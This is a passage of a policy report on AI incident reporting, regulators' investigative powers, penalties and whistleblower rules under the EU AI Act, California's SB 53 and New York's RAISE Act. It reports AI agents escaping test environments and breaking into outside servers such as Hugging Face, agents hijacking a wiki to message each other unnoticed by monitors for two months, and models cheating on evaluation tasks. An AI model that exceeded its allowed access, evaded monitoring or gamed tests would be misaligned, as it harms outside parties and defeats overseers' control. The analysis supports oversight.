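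The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts were unsure how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. A developer could argue that it never intended a real-world test, and the AI Office could answer that the model affected real servers at Hugging Face, regardless of intent. The second reading seems closer to the exemption's purpose, which is to leave research alone while it affects nobody outside the laboratory. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

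The breach would also have to count as a serious incident. An intrusion that did little lasting damage might not count as serious harm to property under the Act, but the Code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed the Code. If OpenAI had first learned of its models' role on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, its report would have been due by 21 July, the day of its public statement. California's 15-day deadline would have been 31 July.

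Accounts differ on when the EU learned of the breach. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. But a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Both accounts could be true, since companies report to the AI Office, not to Parliament, and Benifei may well have first read about the breach on OpenAI's website.

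The record of OpenAI's other incidents is less clear. In May, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). He wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders can't judge whether it arrived "without undue delay". Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The accounts may conflict because some outlets confused this report with the one about Hugging Face.

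Euractiv also found that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI said the agents had used it for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim about security flaws. If OpenAI is right, there may have been nothing serious to report, but the AI Office would need the agents' records to check.

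The Next Web points out that none of OpenAI's monitoring caught the wiki takeover. Outside researchers found it after the agents had made roughly 18,000 posts over two months. A strict reporting deadline would not have helped, because the countdown would have started only when OpenAI noticed the takeover.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. It was also preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

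### Would New York's law have covered it?

New York's act was not yet in force in July 2026. If it had been, OpenAI would have faced the same definition as in California and the same dispute over deception and catastrophic risk. The main difference would have been the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

The RAISE Act's original version would have made a report much more likely. It covered several kinds of "safety incident" that required no injury, including a frontier model acting on its own in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. The breach fits both descriptions. The incident also had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so OpenAI could still have argued that the breach showed no such increase, but nobody would have had to prove deception. The March 2026 amendment replaced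 this definition with California's.

California's vetoed SB 1047 had similar wording and would also have required reports of autonomous behaviour and failed controls if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Its author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local he believed it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The wording supports him, though he has an interest in defending his own bill.

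New York could still require more disclosure than California without changing its statute. The DFS office could use its rulemaking power to make developers disclose every escape from a test environment, for example in their regular summaries of internal use. A developer could challenge such a rule in court by arguing that legislators deliberately chose the narrower definition.

### Proposals to widen reporting

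Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and cyberattacks, and failures of safety or security. Developers would have to report theft of a model or loss of control even if it caused no harm. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have rulemaking power, so they can update the list as people learn which events matter, and investigative powers, so they can obtain details that a first report leaves out.

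Those details would make a report far more useful for checking a developer's claims. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the public couldn't answer about the Hugging Face breach when they wrote in July:

- How hard was it to escape from the test environment?
- Did the instructions put the models under strong pressure to succeed?
- How long did OpenAI take to detect the breach and stop it?
- Had there been similar incidents that should have warned the company?

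If the environment was badly built, the breach is evidence more about OpenAI's security than about the models, but if it was well built, other developers' environments may be unsafe too. An official could not tell which from a one-paragraph report to Cal OES.

A broader definition could include near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses such a definition and describes it as consistent with safety research in other fields, but doesn't suggest that legislators could adopt the wording unchanged. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters, which may give a regulator only one data point in a decade.

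California's government now supports wider reporting in principle. Under recommendations released on 18 November, the state would "expand safety incident reporting" and require verified protocols for containing and shutting down models, according to the Governor of California. The announcement gives no new definition, threshold or deadline, so it is still unclear whether the expanded duty would cover another breach like this one. Ziosi and colleagues also argue that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they list how to triage that information among the state's main choices.

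OpenAI has called for SB 53 to be stronger. In September it published an internal framework meant to speed up its reporting of misalignment and disclosed further cases, according to Euractiv. But the framework is voluntary, and a company that volunteers details may attract more criticism than a competitor that doesn't.

### The case for a high threshold

With a lower threshold, officials could receive so many trivial reports that they miss the few that matter. Arnold and Llerena note that METR has found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Suppose five developers each run 200,000 tests a year, and a model breaks a rule in 1% of them. If every case were reportable, Cal OES would receive 10,000 reports a year. Reading them would take about 11 full-time staff, at two hours per report.

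Aviation shows that a large volume of reports is manageable with a suitable system. Each year NASA receives roughly 100,000 confidential reports, most about minor problems, from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. But NASA has run this system since 1976 and has experienced analysts to read the reports. Cal OES has run its own for less than a year, and it usually responds to fires, floods and earthquakes.

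Reports can also reveal weaknesses. A full account of how a model got past its developer's monitoring would help an attacker, or arguably a later model that came across it in its training data. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests and requires officials to consider security and trade secrets before forwarding them. These rules reduce the danger, though a government database of unfixed flaws would still attract attackers. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a rapid report would interfere with containing an incident, the developer could send a simple notice first and the details after the incident is resolved.

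Like the summaries of internal use, a duty to report could discourage companies from looking for problems. Regulators can weaken this incentive by treating a report as information rather than an admission of wrongdoing. The European Commission takes this position on serious incident reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and setting minimum requirements for risk assessments.

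These objections are strong against a duty to report every instance of odd behaviour, but much weaker against a narrow addition to the present list. For example, a law could require a report whenever a model, without instructions to do so, gains unauthorised access to a computer system outside the company. The developer's logs and the victim's records could both confirm the access, and nobody would first have to decide whether the model was deceptive or how much catastrophic risk had increased. The rule would have covered Hugging Face and the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered. The governor's office cites "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and a small team could read that many reports. Developers could report minor rule-breaking inside tests as a quarterly count, together with the number of runs.

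### The first figures from California

From January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published figures. The Cal OES web page for the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and the public can submit reports, but doesn't give the number received. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

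Cal OES's first report could truthfully record no incidents for 2026, even though OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that year. A zero could mean that developers had no qualifying incidents, didn't notice them or didn't report them. Legislators could better distinguish these possibilities if Cal OES also published how many reports it received from the public and how many it rejected as below the threshold. SB 53 doesn't require either figure, but its reporting provisions don't appear to prevent Cal OES from including them.

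## Regulators' powers to investigate and punish

Regulators need their own powers to investigate when a developer doesn't report an incident or describes it only vaguely. The European Commission can demand documents, test the model and order a company to take it off the market. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give state officials much weaker powers. Under both laws, the main sanction is a lawsuit by the attorney general, which can cost a large developer at most a few million dollars per violation.

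### The Commission's powers, from the mildest to the harshest

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a series of escalating powers, each with its own condition, starting with document requests.

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When the information it has is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risk at EU level |
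| Require safeguards (Article 93) | When an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | When this is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | When a developer has intentionally or negligently broken the Act, answered a request badly, refused access to a model or ignored a required measure |

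Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a violation. The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This power is useful for checking compliance because the Commission's AI Office can ask for internal records that outsiders never see.

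**Evaluation.** Documents can't show whether a safeguard works, so Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test models after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The AI Office can investigate systemic risk with or without an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights and the computers that run it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

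The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. To judge their independence, it considers shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert but can't choose one.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to require new safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the developer doesn't keep its commitment.

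**Fines.** *Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings. The implementing regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to respond, in up to 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. This long time limit helps when evidence surfaces late, as it did when OpenAI's agents used a German wiki for two months before outsiders noticed.

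The Commission doesn't have to use these powers in order. It can skip evaluating a model and fine a company for breaking the Act, for example if the company never reported a serious incident.

### Can the AI Office reject a finding that a risk is acceptable?

The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk even if the developer has fully followed its own framework. This is the largest difference between the EU law and those of California and New York. The clearest legal ground is Article 93's rule on safeguards, which applies if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about such a risk. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the developer broke a rule.

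In the earlier fictional example, a developer's model could help criminals attack an electricity distributor. The model's filter failed in 3% of attempts, and the developer suspended accounts after three blocked requests. An AI Office evaluator who opened 30 accounts would get 90 attempts, and the chance of getting past the filter at least once would be 1 - 0.97^90, or about 94%. The Commission could cite that result as evidence for serious concern and require the developer to verify its users' identities.

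The case would be harder if the AI Office accepted all the developer's facts, including its estimate of 0.02 additional attacks a year, but thought that was too many. The law sets no limit, so the Commission would have to argue that even this rate justified serious concern because a blackout could do so much harm. The developer could challenge the order in the EU's courts. On complex technical questions, those courts usually check the Commission's assessment for clear errors rather than redo it, so the Commission would have some room for judgement but would still need evidence.

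A second ground is Article 55, which obliges developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If the developer had never considered that attackers might open many accounts, the Commission could find its risk assessment negligent and fine the developer. The Commission's power to order compliance is narrower. Article 93 lets it require measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. The article doesn't mention Article 55, so the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model before it can require a safeguard against systemic risk.

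Read literally, Article 93 means the Commission needs an evaluation before it can require an identity check, but not before it can take the whole model off the market. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

These powers usually apply after a release, but the implementing regulation also lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of infringement (one based on how the evidence looks at first sight). A developer might challenge this power, because Articles 92 and 101 authorise the Commission only to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions temporary bans.

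### What the AI Office has done so far

The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and it reserves its formal powers for cases where these aren't enough. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. The request document was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU.

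Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions covered:

- how developers protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
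- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These questions are mostly about procedures. The answers can show whether a developer has a monitoring system, but the AI Office would need logs or its own tests to find out whether the system works.

Virkkunen wouldn't name the recipients. She confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models, but said the Commission had left out others with which it was already in close contact. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, likewise reports that the requests went mainly to companies outside the AI Office's informal talks. The August requests may therefore have missed some of the companies with the most capable models. According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that ignored the first. Separate questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies.

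The Commission became firmer after the public learned more about OpenAI's agents. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen recounts. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), by the news agency dpa-AFX, reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their models. The Commission did so because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

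The questions to the two companies were more specific than those in August. According to a report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The AI Office can later compare a count of incidents with victims' records.

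In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and preparing for possible formal investigations. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), but Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Under that theory, the Commission would not have to show that the escaped model was itself on the market, though it would probably still need to connect the failure to a model the Act covers.

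The known break-ins at Hugging Face and at the organisations that Anthropic's models entered took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so the companies could also argue that a fine for earlier conduct would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a company had failed to correct its risk assessment afterwards.

As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have used Articles 92, 93 or 101. Cornelißen says the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September, but he doesn't describe this as a formal evaluation under the Act.

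Staffing limits how much testing the AI Office can do itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, about a third of the 100 that the Code's drafters thought its safety unit needed. If those 36 people formed six teams, and each team could test one model for one risk in 20 working days, they could complete 66 tests in a year of 220 working days. If ten developers each released four models a year, testing every model for the Code's four specified risks would take 160 tests. The unit could do about 40% of them if it did nothing else. It will have to choose which claims to check, and outside experts could help with some of the rest.

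### California separates the office that reads from the office that sues

In California, Cal OES receives incident reports and the confidential summaries of internal use, but it can't fine a company or take it to court. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The attorney general can do so when a large developer:

- fails to publish or send a compliant document;
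- makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- doesn't follow its own framework.

SB 53 gives neither office an express power to demand more evidence before a lawsuit. If a developer reports that a model "briefly evaded monitoring", for example, Cal OES can ask for the activity logs, but the developer can refuse without breaking SB 53. Cal OES's only rulemaking power under the law is to designate federal incident reporting rules that developers may follow in place of California's.

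The attorney general has more options under California's general investigative law, which lets the heads of state departments subpoena documents and question witnesses about possible violations, even before filing a lawsuit. Courts generally enforce such a subpoena if the investigation is within the department's authority, the demand is specific enough and the documents are relevant. The attorney general could probably use this power to obtain the logs that Cal OES can't demand, and could seek more documents once a lawsuit was under way.

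But the attorney general needs a reason to investigate, and the evidence that might provide one goes to another office, Cal OES. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to pass that evidence on, so the attorney general might never learn of a suspicious pattern in it.

SB 53 itself provides only for civil penalties and gives no official the power to take a model off the market or require a safeguard. The attorney general might use California's general law against unlawful business practices to seek a court order making a company follow its framework, but the order would enforce only what the company had already promised.

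### New York's office can write rules, but the attorney general seeks the penalties

New York's DFS office will have a more active role than Cal OES once the RAISE Act is in force. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office that identify the company and its owners, and must pay fees towards the office's running costs. The statements contain little information about how dangerous a company's models are, but they give the office a list of the companies that accept that the Act covers them. An official can compare that list with public information about who is training large models, and ask why a company is missing. The fees make the office less dependent on the state budget. SB 53 provides no similar income for Cal OES.

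The office could use its rulemaking power to partly make up for the lack of a provision like Article 91. It might, for instance, require developers to attach test records to their summaries of internal use, or to log every exception to their frameworks.

As in California, the attorney general has to bring a civil action to penalize a developer for breaking the RAISE Act's safety duties, and a court sets the amount. New York's attorney general can also issue subpoenas under an older state law against repeated fraud or illegality. Because the DFS office doesn't decide the penalties, it and the attorney general will have to cooperate. This should be easier than in California because the act expressly lets the office share developers' summaries.

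### How the penalties compare

For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU fine is 3% of that, or €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

| Developer's annual turnover | Maximum EU fine | California, per violation | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 million | €15 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
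| €20 billion | €600 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The larger developer takes in €600 million in about 11 days and $1 million in less than half an hour. The maximum state penalties don't rise with a company's size, so they take the smallest share of revenue from the richest developers.

Suppose this developer could earn an extra €60 million by skipping a test that its framework requires and releasing a model ten days early. If a dollar is worth roughly one euro, California's maximum penalty for one violation would take less than 2% of that gain, even if the attorney general was certain to win. The expected EU fine would exceed the gain if the developer thought it had more than a 10% chance of receiving the maximum. The actual chance of a fine that large is probably much smaller than 10%. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of the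 infringement and any commitments the company has made, and the EU's highest court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

State penalties could add up, depending on what counts as one violation. If a company commits in its framework to a weekly security check and skips 30, California's attorney general might claim 30 violations and up to $30 million under SB 53. The company would answer that it had made one mistake that lasted 30 weeks. SB 53 doesn't define "violation", but it ties the penalty to the violation's severity. Under New York's scale, 30 violations could cost up to $88 million if a court treated every one after the first as a subsequent violation.

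### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell a regulator which documents to ask for. An attorney general has little reason to subpoena a developer that claims in its transparency report to have "completed all required tests", unless an engineer discloses that managers cancelled the last one. Whistleblowers are especially important in California, where officials have no routine way to look for such facts.

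SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. If the employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the employee every month on the investigation and share reports with directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in a report.

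Critics object that few people qualify as covered employees. The definition includes only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team would normally qualify, but a salesperson who overheard managers discussing a concealed incident would not. Neither would a contractor or an outside evaluator, who may know more about a model's weaknesses than most staff.

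California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves, fills part of this gap. It protects any employee who tells the government about something they reasonably believe is illegal, so the salesperson could report the concealed incident. It doesn't generally protect employees who disclose a danger that breaks no law. An engineer outside the safety team might believe that the company's framework allows it to release a dangerous model. Because SB 53 lets companies choose their own thresholds, the release could be legal, and the engineer's warning might have no protection. The narrow definition therefore matters most when an employee believes the framework itself is inadequate.

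An early version of New York's RAISE bill had its own whistleblower protections, but legislators removed them and the amended act doesn't restore them, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law. That law is broader than SB 53's special rules in that it covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety as well as violations of the law. But employees must normally try to notify their employer before going to the authorities, unless, for example, they reasonably fear physical harm. The labour law also has no equivalent of SB 53's anonymous channel with monthly updates.

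According to Mätzler, the AI Office has set up a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build products on others' models. People can use the whistleblower tool anonymously. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. It is less clear how much the directive helps an employee in San Francisco, where most of the leading developers have their safety teams. The employee can report to the AI Office, but a Californian court hearing an unfair dismissal claim would apply American law, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports.

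Whistleblowers are an unreliable substitute for inspections, even with strong protection. They have to notice a problem, understand that it matters and risk their careers. In a small team, managers may guess who spoke. From January 2027, California's attorney general must give the legislature and the governor anonymised information each year about the reports received from covered employees. A low number of reports would be as hard to interpret as a low count of incidents, since employees may be afraid to come forward.

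### Should regulators check compliance systematically?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, rightly criticises SB 53 for lacking a systematic way to verify that developers comply. No California official has a duty to check whether a company follows its own framework, so enforcement depends on incidents, leaks and outside researchers. The attorney general may therefore never learn that a company has broken its promises.

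European campaigners make a similar complaint about the AI Act, despite the Commission's stronger powers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results, and to use its full range of powers if the information requests aren't enough.

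California's legislators gave reasons for a lighter approach in SB 53's findings, which call for "targeted interventions" that balance the technology's benefits against its risks and use the industry's expertise. The legislature wanted more transparency and acknowledged that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. The best tests change every year, so an inspector with a fixed checklist could spend months confirming that companies had run an obsolete test. Heavy penalties might also lead companies to promise less in their frameworks.

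These are good arguments against fixed technical standards, but inspections, like the compliance audits New York dropped, don't need such standards. Suppose a framework contains 60 specific promises and the company has broken three. An inspector who checked 10 at random would have a 43% chance of finding at least one broken promise, and checking 20 would raise the chance to 71%. Article 91 already lets the AI Office request the records for such a check.

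Companies would have to spend time answering inspectors' requests, and the details of their safeguards, like incident reports, would attract hackers. A regulator can limit both problems by asking for small samples and examining the most sensitive records at the company's premises. Inspections could also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, so a state that introduced inspections would need to require more specific promises too, as the Code does.
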